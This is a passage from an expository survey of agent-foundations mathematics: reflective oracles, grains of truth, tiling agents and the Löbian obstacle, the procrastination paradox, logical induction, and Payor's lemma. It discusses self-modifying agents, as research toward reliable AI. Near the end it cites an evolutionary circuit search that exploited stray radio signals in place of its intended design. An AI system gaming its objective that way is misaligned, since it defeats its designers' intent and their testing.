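The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 otherwise. For example, if action 0 pays 20 dollars, with utility 1, and action 1 pays 15 dollars, with utility 0.75, then E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, and the agent takes action 0. The oracle's answer can be random only when the actions are equally good, so the randomness doesn't lower the agent's expected utility. The agent makes only one call to the oracle, so it always halts, and another agent's E can safely simulate it.

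In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, let x be the chance that the matcher plays heads, and let y be the chance that the mismatcher does. Heads gives the matcher an expected utility of y and tails gives it 1 − y, so the matcher's E outputs 1 with probability y. By the same calculation, the mismatcher's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the matcher would always play heads, so the mismatcher would always play tails and y would be 0, a contradiction. If y were below 1/2, the same argument would make y equal to 1, which is also a contradiction. So y is 1/2, and similar reasoning shows that x is also 1/2. The two players together behave like the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

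This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for any number of such agents, their action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

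The result does not fully explain how rational players come to expect the same equilibrium. If two drivers have to choose a side of the road, some reflective oracles make both keep left and others make both keep right. Because the drivers consult the same oracle, it never makes one certain to keep left and the other certain to keep right. But the theory does not explain where this shared oracle comes from or why it leads to one side rather than the other.

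Games can also be used to find an oracle's answers. Take a finite set of n queries about programs that each ask the oracle at most B questions, all from that set. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give suitable answers, so any algorithm that finds equilibria can find them. The game needs so many players because a program can ask a question twice and get independent answers. Suppose a program asks twice whether its chance of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and outputs 1 unless both answers are yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the chance is 1 − x². This has to equal 1/2, so x is √(1/2), about 0.71. No player's expected payoff can contain the square of another player's probability, so the construction adds copies of players, and further players whose bets force each copy to use the same probability as the original.

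### Approaching the oracle with an ordinary program

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that a program can approach one particular reflective oracle in the limit:

1. List all queries. A candidate at level k gives each of the first k queries a chance of yes that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. Run the programs in these queries for k steps each, using the candidate's answers. Allow for rounding, and discard any run that needs more steps or a later query. The remaining runs give lower limits on the chances of outputs 1 and 0. Reject the candidate if these limits show that one of its answers is wrong.
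3. If the candidate passes, look for one at level k + 1 that passes and differs from it by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ on each earlier query. If there is none, go back and try a different candidate.

A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives a sequence of candidates that never fails. Each level has finitely many candidates, so the search returns to it only finitely often and eventually settles on a final choice there. These final choices converge to a reflective oracle. However, the search has no test for whether a choice is final. It is also very large, with about 39 million candidates at level 5 alone.

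A reflective oracle does not solve the halting problem, even with exact answers. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and output 1 if it finds one. If a counterexample exists, the oracle must answer yes when asked whether the chance of output 1 is above 1/2. If none exists, the program never halts and the oracle may answer either way, so a yes does not show whether there is a counterexample.

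Leike and colleagues prove that no other way of questioning the oracle works for every reflective oracle. If one did, it would work for the oracle that the search approaches. A program could then use it to calculate the probability that this oracle answers yes to a question about the program itself, and do the opposite of the likelier answer. The program's output would be certain, so the oracle's answer would also have to be certain, and it would be wrong. The program that merely queries the oracle and does the opposite causes no contradiction, because it receives only a random answer, not the probabilities behind it.

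### The grain of truth problem

The agents in the equilibrium theorem have accurate models of the game and of one another, but agents usually have to learn how others behave. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally on its beliefs and gives the others' actual strategies a positive prior probability, called a grain of truth. The difficulty is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are unsure which strategy in the class they face.

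Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in their class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The class includes one strategy that never defects first. A player who believes that its opponent uses a strategy from this class does best to use one as well. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best strategy may be outside the class. The same is true of the class of all computable strategies, because the best reply to all of them at once is generally not computable.

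Their solution is the class of everything that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. To show that it contains the optimal strategies, they use the oracle for two tasks that an ordinary program cannot perform:

- Some programs in the class may never produce an output, so their probabilities may add up to less than 1. By asking about different values of q, a program can locate the point where the oracle's answers change from yes to no, and use it as a probability. This assigns the missing probability consistently, and the resulting average over the whole class is itself in the class.
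- An ordinary program that compares the values of two actions with ever greater precision may never find out that they are equal. The oracle can choose between them in a single call, because when they are equal either answer is acceptable.

The same method extends AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so none of these environments contains another AIXI. With a reflective oracle, the agent's environments can include agents of its own kind. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judges this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. The main reason is that the search for an oracle provides an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. This is a better result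 than anyone has shown for AIXI itself.

A grain of truth is not enough if the agents also have to learn what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third, although either could win every round by predicting the other. Each agent's prior makes it almost certain that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so it acts optimally on its beliefs by never experimenting.

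Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap. Such an agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were real, and then draws again. It therefore explores enough to correct a bad prior. Leike and colleagues show that if all the agents in a computable environment use Thompson sampling, then for any ε above 0, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best reply tends to 1. The proofs are in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The agents still may not learn how to act in situations that never arise.

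*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) repairs and extends this work. The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to its agents when everyone knew the game and knew that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues point out that it neither constructed the required class of strategies nor proved the claim, and that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. They supply the missing proof and extend the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs.

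The proof needs a single strategy in the class to represent an unknown strategy in the class. For each member, this strategy must give every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. A weighted average of all the members would do this, but if a program can approach the weights only from below, it is unclear whether the average belongs to the class. Wyeth and colleagues therefore write a program that has access to its own source code, queries the oracle for the probability that it would make the moves so far, and divides by that probability. The program never has to run itself, and its strategy belongs to the class.

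If every player uses this strategy as its model of each opponent and acts optimally, play in a known repeated game almost surely comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may require random choices, as in Matching Pennies, although a player acting on fixed beliefs always has a deterministic best strategy. The deterministic strategy may lie outside the class, because breaking every tie deterministically can take more than the oracle provides. Wyeth and colleagues also use the oracle to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices. All their strategies are computable in the limit, but the players must still share an oracle.

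### Agents that treat their own choices as evidence

AIXI predicts what it will observe after each action it might take, but treats the action itself as a free choice. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also predict their own actions, because they have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

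This changes its behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects alone gets 3 while the other gets 0. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects. If the other player cooperates with probability c, whatever the agent does, cooperating has an expected value of 2c and defecting has 2c + 1, so the agent defects. Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcome the agent expects given that it takes that action. If the agent assigns probability s to its copy making the same choice, cooperating has an expected value of 2s and defecting has s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so the agent cooperates if s is above 3/4.

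Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to guarantee a grain of truth, with a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same program can describe both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always makes the agent's policy and its environment somewhat correlated. The agent therefore has some reason to expect others to resemble it before meeting them, though a small correlation would not raise s to 3/4 in the example.

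The choice between causal and evidential decision theory remains disputed, and the oracle doesn't settle it, since agents of either kind can use one. In their convergence result, Meulemans and colleagues prove only that their agents approach a state in which each acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs about itself and the others. Those beliefs may be wrong. For example, an agent that has always defected may remain mistaken about what its copy would do if the agent cooperated, because it has never observed that case.

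## Getting an agent to trust its successor

An agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do. An agent with a reflective oracle can do this, but Demski points out in *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for help with research on trust between agents, that real agents cannot. Someone who could predict every move of a chess program would have no use for the program. Likewise, an agent that builds a successor because the successor will choose better has to trust it on general grounds, such as how it reasons, without knowing its choices in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this a requirement in their 2013 paper on self-modifying agents and called it the Vingean principle.

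### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent has a goal G and takes an action b only after proving "if I take b, then G", written b → G, in a theory T. The agent considers building a successor with the same goal, rule and theory.

The agent doesn't know what the successor will do. It knows only that if the successor takes b, the successor has found a proof in T that b → G. To conclude that G will hold, the agent has to prove in T, for every action b that the successor might take:

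if T proves "b → G", then b → G.

By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only if it proves b → G itself. So the agent can approve the successor only if T already proves that every action the successor might take would achieve G, including bad actions it would never choose.

Adding the missing conditionals to T as axioms doesn't help, because the successor would then use the enlarged theory, and the agent would need the corresponding conditionals about that theory. If a theory did contain "if this theory proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1.

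### Successors with weaker theories

The agent can avoid this by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus the axiom "if Tₖ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last agent can't approve a successor that uses PA or anything stronger.

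Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the chain. An agent could use all the theories Tₖ combined and approve a successor that uses any particular Tₖ, such as T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀. But it has to choose some finite k, and after that the chain has at most k more steps. Logicians can extend the series by numbering further theories with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain still ends.

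This is a strange limitation for an agent meant to improve itself, since every rewrite leaves it less able to approve the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, so that the pattern can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined this work at the workshops of November 2012 and April 2013.

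### Chains that never reach the bottom

A chain of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each trusting the next, could continue forever. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates the danger with a parable. A mathematician claims that infinitely many people have proved a certain theorem. Her proof cites her advisor's proof, her advisor's proof cites the previous advisor's, and so on, and nobody has ever given any other reason to believe the theorem.

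The obvious way to define such a chain is to let Tₙ be PA together with "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Each definition refers to the next, so it isn't clear that any such theories exist. Stiennon, in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, reports a proof by Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits definitions of this kind. But the theories in this particular sequence are all inconsistent. They would be inconsistent even if each proved only that the next was consistent, as long as PA could prove that every theory in the chain contains PA and does this:

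1. Let Y be the sentence "at least one theory in the chain is consistent". Every Tₙ proves Y, and PA can prove that it does.
2. The theory PA + Y proves that some Tₙ is consistent. Since that Tₙ contains PA and proves Y, PA + Y must be consistent too.
3. PA + Y has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so PA proves "not Y".
4. Every Tₙ contains PA, so it proves both Y and "not Y".

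Christiano and Fallenstein found a chain that avoids this at the December 2013 workshop, as described by Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. In their chain, Tₙ is PA with one extra axiom:

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, no number codes such a proof. PA can check this for any particular n, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA can't prove that this happens for every n, because it can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the argument above stops at step 1.

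The proof that the chain is consistent first considers what would happen if ZFC were not:

1. Reason inside ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n that codes a proof of 0 = 1. The extra axiom of Tₙ has a false condition, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Working backwards, Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all theories of this kind are consistent.
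2. ZFC therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
3. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
4. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The rest follow in order, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that it is and that it isn't.

The theories are also sound (everything they prove is true of the ordinary numbers), because each adds only one axiom to PA, and that axiom is true.

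An agent would like to know more about its successor's theory than that it is consistent, but consistency is enough for some goals. Since PA can verify a counterexample to any false Π1 sentence, a consistent theory that contains PA proves only true Π1 sentences, and an agent using Tₙ can trust all those that Tₙ₊₁ proves. Fallenstein gives the goal "do not destroy the world" as an example. If a computer could check whether the world still exists at any given time t, this goal would be a Π1 sentence, and agents using these theories could keep approving their successors forever.

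Each theory in the chain is still slightly weaker than the one before, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove this itself. But logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, and these ordinals can never increase along the chain. They also can't decrease infinitely often, so they are all the same from some point on.

### The agents who never press the button

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper had already given an infinite chain of theories, each proving the next sound, so that agents could trust each other about every kind of goal. These theories are consistent but prove some false sentences. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong proved that every such chain has this defect. They call this result the procrastination theorem, and Yudkowsky presents it in a workshop note for MIRI.

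Imagine one agent for each day, with agent n using Tₙ. They all want somebody to press a button at least once, and it doesn't matter when. Each agent looks for a proof that some later agent will press it. If the agent finds one, it leaves the button alone, and otherwise it presses. Agent n can reason as follows:

1. Agent n + 1 will either press the button or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that some later agent will.
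2. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. So in the second case, too, some later agent will press the button.
3. Therefore some agent after me will press it, and I don't need to.

This is a short proof in Tₙ, so agent n finds it and does nothing. The same happens every day, so no agent ever presses the button, even though each has proved that some agent will.

The theories remain consistent because they have nonstandard models, in which an agent presses the button on a day with a nonstandard number. The sentence "some later agent will press the button" is true in those models even though no agent ever actually presses it.

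Fallenstein and Christiano's chain passes this test. If nobody pressed the button, every agent would have found a proof of a false sentence, which is impossible because the theories are sound. But the agents press it because they lack the trust that the others had. Agent n can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, but this only justifies accepting its proofs of Π1 sentences, and "Some later agent will press the button" is not a Π1 sentence.

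There is little room for a compromise between these two kinds of trust. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no contradictions and no false statements of the form "there is an n such that for all m a checkable property holds". Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from the theorem that no program can list an infinite chain of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. They ask whether such a chain can exist if no program can list it, and find that the answer depends partly on how one presents the sequence. The original theorem is the relevant one for designers of agents, because they would need a chain that a program can produce.

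### Does probability help?

According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but did not use this to show that any agent would trust its successor. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Demski draws the hopeful conclusion that probabilistic self-trust faces no Löbian obstacle.

The outer reflection principle shows what could take the place of a proof of soundness. Suppose that the agent and its successor both use the same P, and that the agent learns only that the successor gives some sentence φ a probability above 0.9. The agent would like to conclude that φ has a probability of at least 0.9:

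P(φ given Pr(⌜φ⌝) > 0.9) ≥ 0.9.

If P(φ) is above 0.9, the agent is certain that Pr(⌜φ⌝) is also above 0.9, so learning this leaves P(φ) unchanged and the inequality holds. If P(φ) is below 0.9, the agent is certain that it will not learn this. The rule can fail only when P(φ) is exactly 0.9, as it is for the liar sentence "Pr of this sentence is below 0.9". So Löb's theorem does not prevent the agent from relying on its successor's judgment about any given sentence whose probability is not exactly 0.9.

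Fallenstein's paper on procrastination in probabilistic logic showed that a system of this kind still fails the test with the button. The failure follows directly from the outer principle. Suppose each agent presses the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. Let Bₙ be the statement "agent n or some later agent presses the button". Then agent n presses exactly when Pr(⌜Bₙ₊₁⌝) < 1.

1. Suppose P(Bₙ) is below 1. Since Bₙ₊₁ implies Bₙ, P(Bₙ₊₁) is also below 1.
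2. By the outer principle, P is certain that Pr(⌜Bₙ₊₁⌝) is below 1, and therefore that agent n presses the button.
3. But then P(Bₙ) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.

So P(Bₙ) is 1 for every n. Agents that act on the actual values of P never press the button, yet P assigns probability 1 to one of them pressing it. Because P violates Gaifman's condition, it can do this even if the probability it assigns to a press by one of the first n agents stays low however large n is. Lowering the threshold doesn't help. If the agents press only when their probability for a later press is below 0.99, the same steps show that this probability is always at least 0.99.

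*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same failure in agents with a reflective oracle. Here Bₙ is a program that simulates agent n, then agent n + 1, and so on, and outputs 1 when one of them presses the button. If no agent ever does, the program never halts, and an oracle may treat such a program as certain to output 1. Every agent then relies on this answer and doesn't press, so the program never halts.

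The paradox requires a goal that loses no value when it is delayed. Suppose instead that pressing the button on day n is worth 0.9ⁿ. Waiting until the next day then loses at least a tenth of the value, so every agent prefers to press at once. But this kind of discounting also implies that, for some finite time t, a flourishing civilisation that lasts until t and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever. Many people would not accept this about their own goals.

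### What a logical inductor believes about its future beliefs

The outer principle describes a reasoner whose probabilities never change, but a successor is useful mainly because it will have thought for longer. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a theorem about trust in later beliefs for logical inductors. Its ingredients are:

- An efficient list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, with a threshold pₙ and a margin δₙ above 0 for each, which an efficient program can also list.
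- A function f that says how long to wait. The day f(n) is always later than n, and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).
- A number Iₙ that measures whether the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be above pₙ. It is 0 if the price is pₙ or lower, 1 if the price is above pₙ + δₙ, and rises in a straight line in between.

We count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and write Eₙ for the expected value at the prices of day n. The theorem says that

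Eₙ(φₙ × Iₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ) − εₙ,

where the errors εₙ shrink to 0 as n grows.

Suppose pₙ is 0.9, f(n) is 2ⁿ, and the reasoner gives Iₙ an expected value of 0.5. The left side must then be at least about 0.45. Dividing by 0.5 shows that the reasoner already gives φₙ a probability of at least about 0.9, conditional on its price for φₙ being above 0.9 on day 2ⁿ. This holds even if it doesn't know what argument will persuade it by then.

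A trader enforces this. If the left side were too low by 0.1 on infinitely many days, the trader could buy shares in the product φₙ × Iₙ on those days and sell pₙ times as many shares in Iₙ. By day f(n) the reasoner knows Iₙ almost exactly. If Iₙ is 0, both kinds of share are worth almost nothing. If Iₙ is above 0, the price of φₙ is above pₙ, so the shares the trader bought are worth at least as much as those it sold. Either way, the trader can close its position with a profit of nearly 0.1 and repeat. It doesn't need to wait for a proof of φₙ, so the theorem also applies to sentences that T neither proves nor disproves.

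The measure Iₙ has to be gradual because of liar sentences. Let χₙ be equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.9". If the reasoner supposes that this price will be 0.9 or more, it should be certain that χₙ is false. But the price approaches 0.9, so the reasoner comes to expect that any excess over 0.9 will be small. A sharp test would count such an excess fully, while Iₙ hardly counts it when the margin is wide.

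This kind of trust avoids the Löbian obstacle because the reasoner never becomes certain that its later beliefs are correct. However, an agent that wants to build a successor needs more than the theorem provides:

- The theorem is about beliefs. It says nothing about whether a later self will use those beliefs to choose good actions.
- It covers only the reasoner's own future prices. A successor that runs a different program could have excellent judgment, but the reasoner would have to learn this from the successor's record or from some other argument.
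- It holds only in the limit, and even a small error matters if Eₙ(Iₙ) is small. If Iₙ has an expected value of 0.001 and the error is 0.01, the inequality requires nothing.

The theorem also doesn't obviously prevent procrastination. Suppose each agent presses the button unless the statement that a later agent will press it has a price of at least 0.9. If no agent ever presses the button, T can't prove this, because a proof would make the price fall and the agents would then press. A trader that bets against a later press therefore never collects.

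### Trust in later decisions

Demski and colleagues study trust in decisions directly. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times. A property tiles if agents that have it do not want to remove it from their later selves.

Many ordinary agents fail this test even when they reason perfectly. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that updates on what it sees refuses to pay after seeing heads, because it then has nothing to gain. But before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth 45 dollars on average, so the agent would rewrite itself to follow that policy if it could.

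Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict by having the agent take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. It never has a reason to modify itself, provided its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it decides. But this is a weak kind of trust, because the agent makes only one decision and so has no later self to trust.

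The older version, UDT 1.0, chooses a response to each observation separately, so the agent has to consider what it will do elsewhere, which can lead to poor coordination. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or a green button twice. It knows which attempt it is on but doesn't remember its first choice. Two greens pay 10 dollars, two reds pay 5 and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent assigns probability r to choosing red on the other attempt, red is worth 5r and green is worth 10(1 − r), so it chooses red whenever r is above 2/3. An agent in this position would benefit from rewriting itself to choose green.

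The main theorem of *Understanding Trust* gives conditions under which a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Each modification can fix only one later choice, and can't force further modifications. The argument compares such a modification with leaving the later choice open:

1. By a fairness assumption, fixing the later choice is worth exactly as much as pretending to fix it and then making the same choice anyway.
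2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of choices, one now and one later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if its later self makes whichever choice is best as it would if it selected the best specific choice now. The paper calls this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
4. By a coordination assumption, the later choice that is best by itself is also part of the best pair.
5. The agent knows that its later self will choose by this rule. So it can do at least as well without the modification.

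The agent never has to know which choice its later self will make, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle, but only barely. Suppose the best specific choice available now is worth 0.5, and the agent expects 0.45 from leaving the decision to its later self, which might make a mistake. The agent would then prefer to fix the choice now. The third step rules out this case by assumption. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They describe their results as sketches and the limits on self-modification as severe.

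They hope to replace this assumption with one that a reasoner with limited computing power could satisfy, starting from logical induction. One problem is that UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Another is that UDT has to consider every state of belief the agent might reach, but a description of such a state is much longer than any sentence the market has yet priced. Eisenstat has an unpublished modification that extends the prices to these long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a theorem would follow from further conditions, such as requiring the expected value of the sum of two quantities to equal the sum of their expected values. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not a good one, and their work produced no tiling theorem. Demski mentions a limited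 tiling result by Eisenstat for agents based on logical induction.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online manuscript that has apparently not been peer-reviewed, tries to weaken the assumption. If the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, it never prefers a modification by more than ε. In the example above, ε is 0.05. The manuscript then uses the auction-based agents of Oesterheld and colleagues to argue that the average of these errors over many rounds tends to zero. This argument needs further assumptions, such as that the agent's choices in different situations are independent, or that the agent keeps exploring.

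Even if the proof is correct, an average is a weak safeguard here, because an agent could still want to modify itself on rare occasions, and one bad modification may be permanent. Demski and colleagues make a related point about learning, that an agent never observes all the consequences of changing itself forever.

### Payor's lemma

Two agents that trust each other can also cooperate. A result that James Payor found offers a way to prove this without Löb's theorem. Let □x mean "T proves x". Löb's theorem says that if T proves □x → x, then T proves x. Payor's lemma says that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. Its proof is short:

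1. Logic alone proves x → (□x → x).
2. Therefore T proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. By the lemma's assumption, □(□x → x) implies x. So T proves □x → x.
4. T can check that proof, so T proves □(□x → x).
5. By the assumption again, T proves x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose each member cooperates if it can prove □x → x. If all the members can prove □x → x, they all cooperate, so □(□x → x) implies x. By the lemma, they do all cooperate. Critch proposed this as a simpler alternative to agreements based on Löb's theorem.

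The proof uses only two facts about □. If T proves x, it proves □x, and if T proves x → y, it proves □x → □y. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, Demski replaces □x with a statement that x has a probability above some threshold p, and shows that the lemma still holds if the same two facts are true of the replacement. He was not sure that these assumptions were reasonable. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* argues that the system with the outer reflection principle satisfies them.

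Most of this is easy to check if we read "T proves" as "P is certain of". If P(x) is 1, P is certain that Pr(⌜x⌝) is above p, for any p below 1. If P is certain that x implies y, then P(y) is at least P(x), and the second fact follows unless P(x) and P(y) are both exactly p. In that case, Pr(⌜x⌝) could be infinitesimally above p and Pr(⌜y⌝) infinitesimally below it. We need the second fact only for step 2 of the lemma, where x implies y by logic alone, so it is enough for P also to be certain that Pr is coherent.

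The sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample to the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, but not to this lemma. When x is 0 = 1, P assigns probability 1 to □x → x, and therefore to □(□x → x). So it can't assign probability 1 to the claim that □(□x → x) implies 0 = 1, and the lemma's assumption fails.

A reference page on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes cooperation between uncertain agents as something the lemma would provide "if it works out". The lemma also concerns what agents believe about each other's cooperation, not whether a successor will choose well, so it complements the tiling theorems but can't replace them.

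### Do real agents need to prove that a successor is sound?

People delegate reasoning all the time without any such proof. Someone can rely on a calculator without encountering Löb's theorem because the calculator follows one fixed procedure for multiplication, and PA can prove that this procedure always gives the right product. A successor that acts on any proof it finds has no comparable limit on what it may conclude.

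A critic of MIRI's work suggested that an agent should accept a modification only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. This rule may reject some safe modifications, but that seems a minor drawback. The reply was that MIRI's work already starts from this rule. The difficulty arises when the modified agent will use the rule too. To prove the first modification safe, the agent then has to prove that every later modification its successor finds a safety proof for will in fact be safe.

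The critic could answer that ordinary evidence is enough, as it is for people. Defenders of the work doubted that it would be enough for an agent that rewrites itself many times. If an agent makes a billion modifications, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, about a thousand will. To keep the total risk near 1%, the chance for each modification must be about one in 100 billion. One participant in the discussion thought that for most modifications a human could reach such confidence only with formally verified proofs. This is a good argument against casual self-modification, but it assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody can detect and reverse them. It also doesn't show that the agent must prove its successor's whole theory sound, rather than verify particular properties of its code.

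Demski has since accepted much of the objection. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, he said he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and relied on less suspicious solutions. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a proof for every action. This removes the need to prove soundness, but the agent still needs some general reason to trust its successor. In the 2025 theorem, that reason is the agent's faith in its later choices, which the theorem assumes.

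Another participant proposed avoiding the problem by keeping the learning algorithm fixed and letting only what it learns become more powerful. Demski replied that if we don't understand what the algorithm has learned, we can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He thought that proving what the system would converge to would not settle this, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge.

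## Running costs and relevance to real AI systems

The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". MIRI paid for the work because it hoped to make advanced AI more reliable, but any practical value has to come from what designers learn from the theory.

### What the algorithm costs

The daily search for prices at which the traders' combined orders gain almost nothing can take a huge amount of computation. Suppose the orders involve 20 sentences and prices in whole cents are precise enough. There are 101²⁰ possible price lists, or about 10⁴⁰, and testing each list can take 2²⁰ checks, about a million, one for each combination of truth values. A machine that made 10¹⁸ checks a second would need about 30 billion times the age of the universe to test every list. Whole cents also soon become too coarse,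 since by day 20 the permitted gain is only about a millionth of a dollar.

A better way of finding prices would shorten this search, but the reasoner would still have to wait for good traders, because only one new trader joins each day. If the list puts short programs first, a trader whose program takes 100 bits may not join until around day 2¹⁰⁰. A designer could move a favourite trader to the front, and the algorithm would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. They chose their definitions to make the theory clear rather than to make the algorithm efficient.

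Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a small implementation that puts simplicity ahead of speed. Its example makes two updates on a few sentences about the sky and the world. After the first update, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1, and "the sky is blue | the sky is green" has a price of 0. If the bar means "or", as it usually does in code, these prices are incoherent. A bettor could sell a ticket on the first sentence for 1 dollar and get a ticket on the second for nothing. Whenever the first ticket pays, so does the second, so the bettor is sure to keep the dollar. Logical induction allows this because it rules out only unlimited profits over infinitely many days. The example shows how the code works, but two updates are too few to test whether the prices become reasonable.

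### MIRI's case for the research

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that almost all of an advanced AI's reasoning will involve logical uncertainty. The AI will have to judge the consequences of a plan, the effects of running a program and the implications of an observation without having time to derive them all, so its designers need to know what makes such reasoning reliable.

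They do not think testing is enough, and give an example from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant.

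Soares and Fallenstein's main analogy is with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board never determines the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through a tree of all possible moves and replies. Nobody can search the whole tree, but that search defines what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for reasoning in general. On this view, the amount of computation the logical induction algorithm needs matters no more than the size of the full chess tree.

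But the chess tree sets a stricter standard. It determines whether each position is won, lost or drawn, so it can show that a particular move is a mistake. The logical induction criterion allows bad probabilities on any finite number of days, so it can never show that the probability assigned on a particular day is a mistake.

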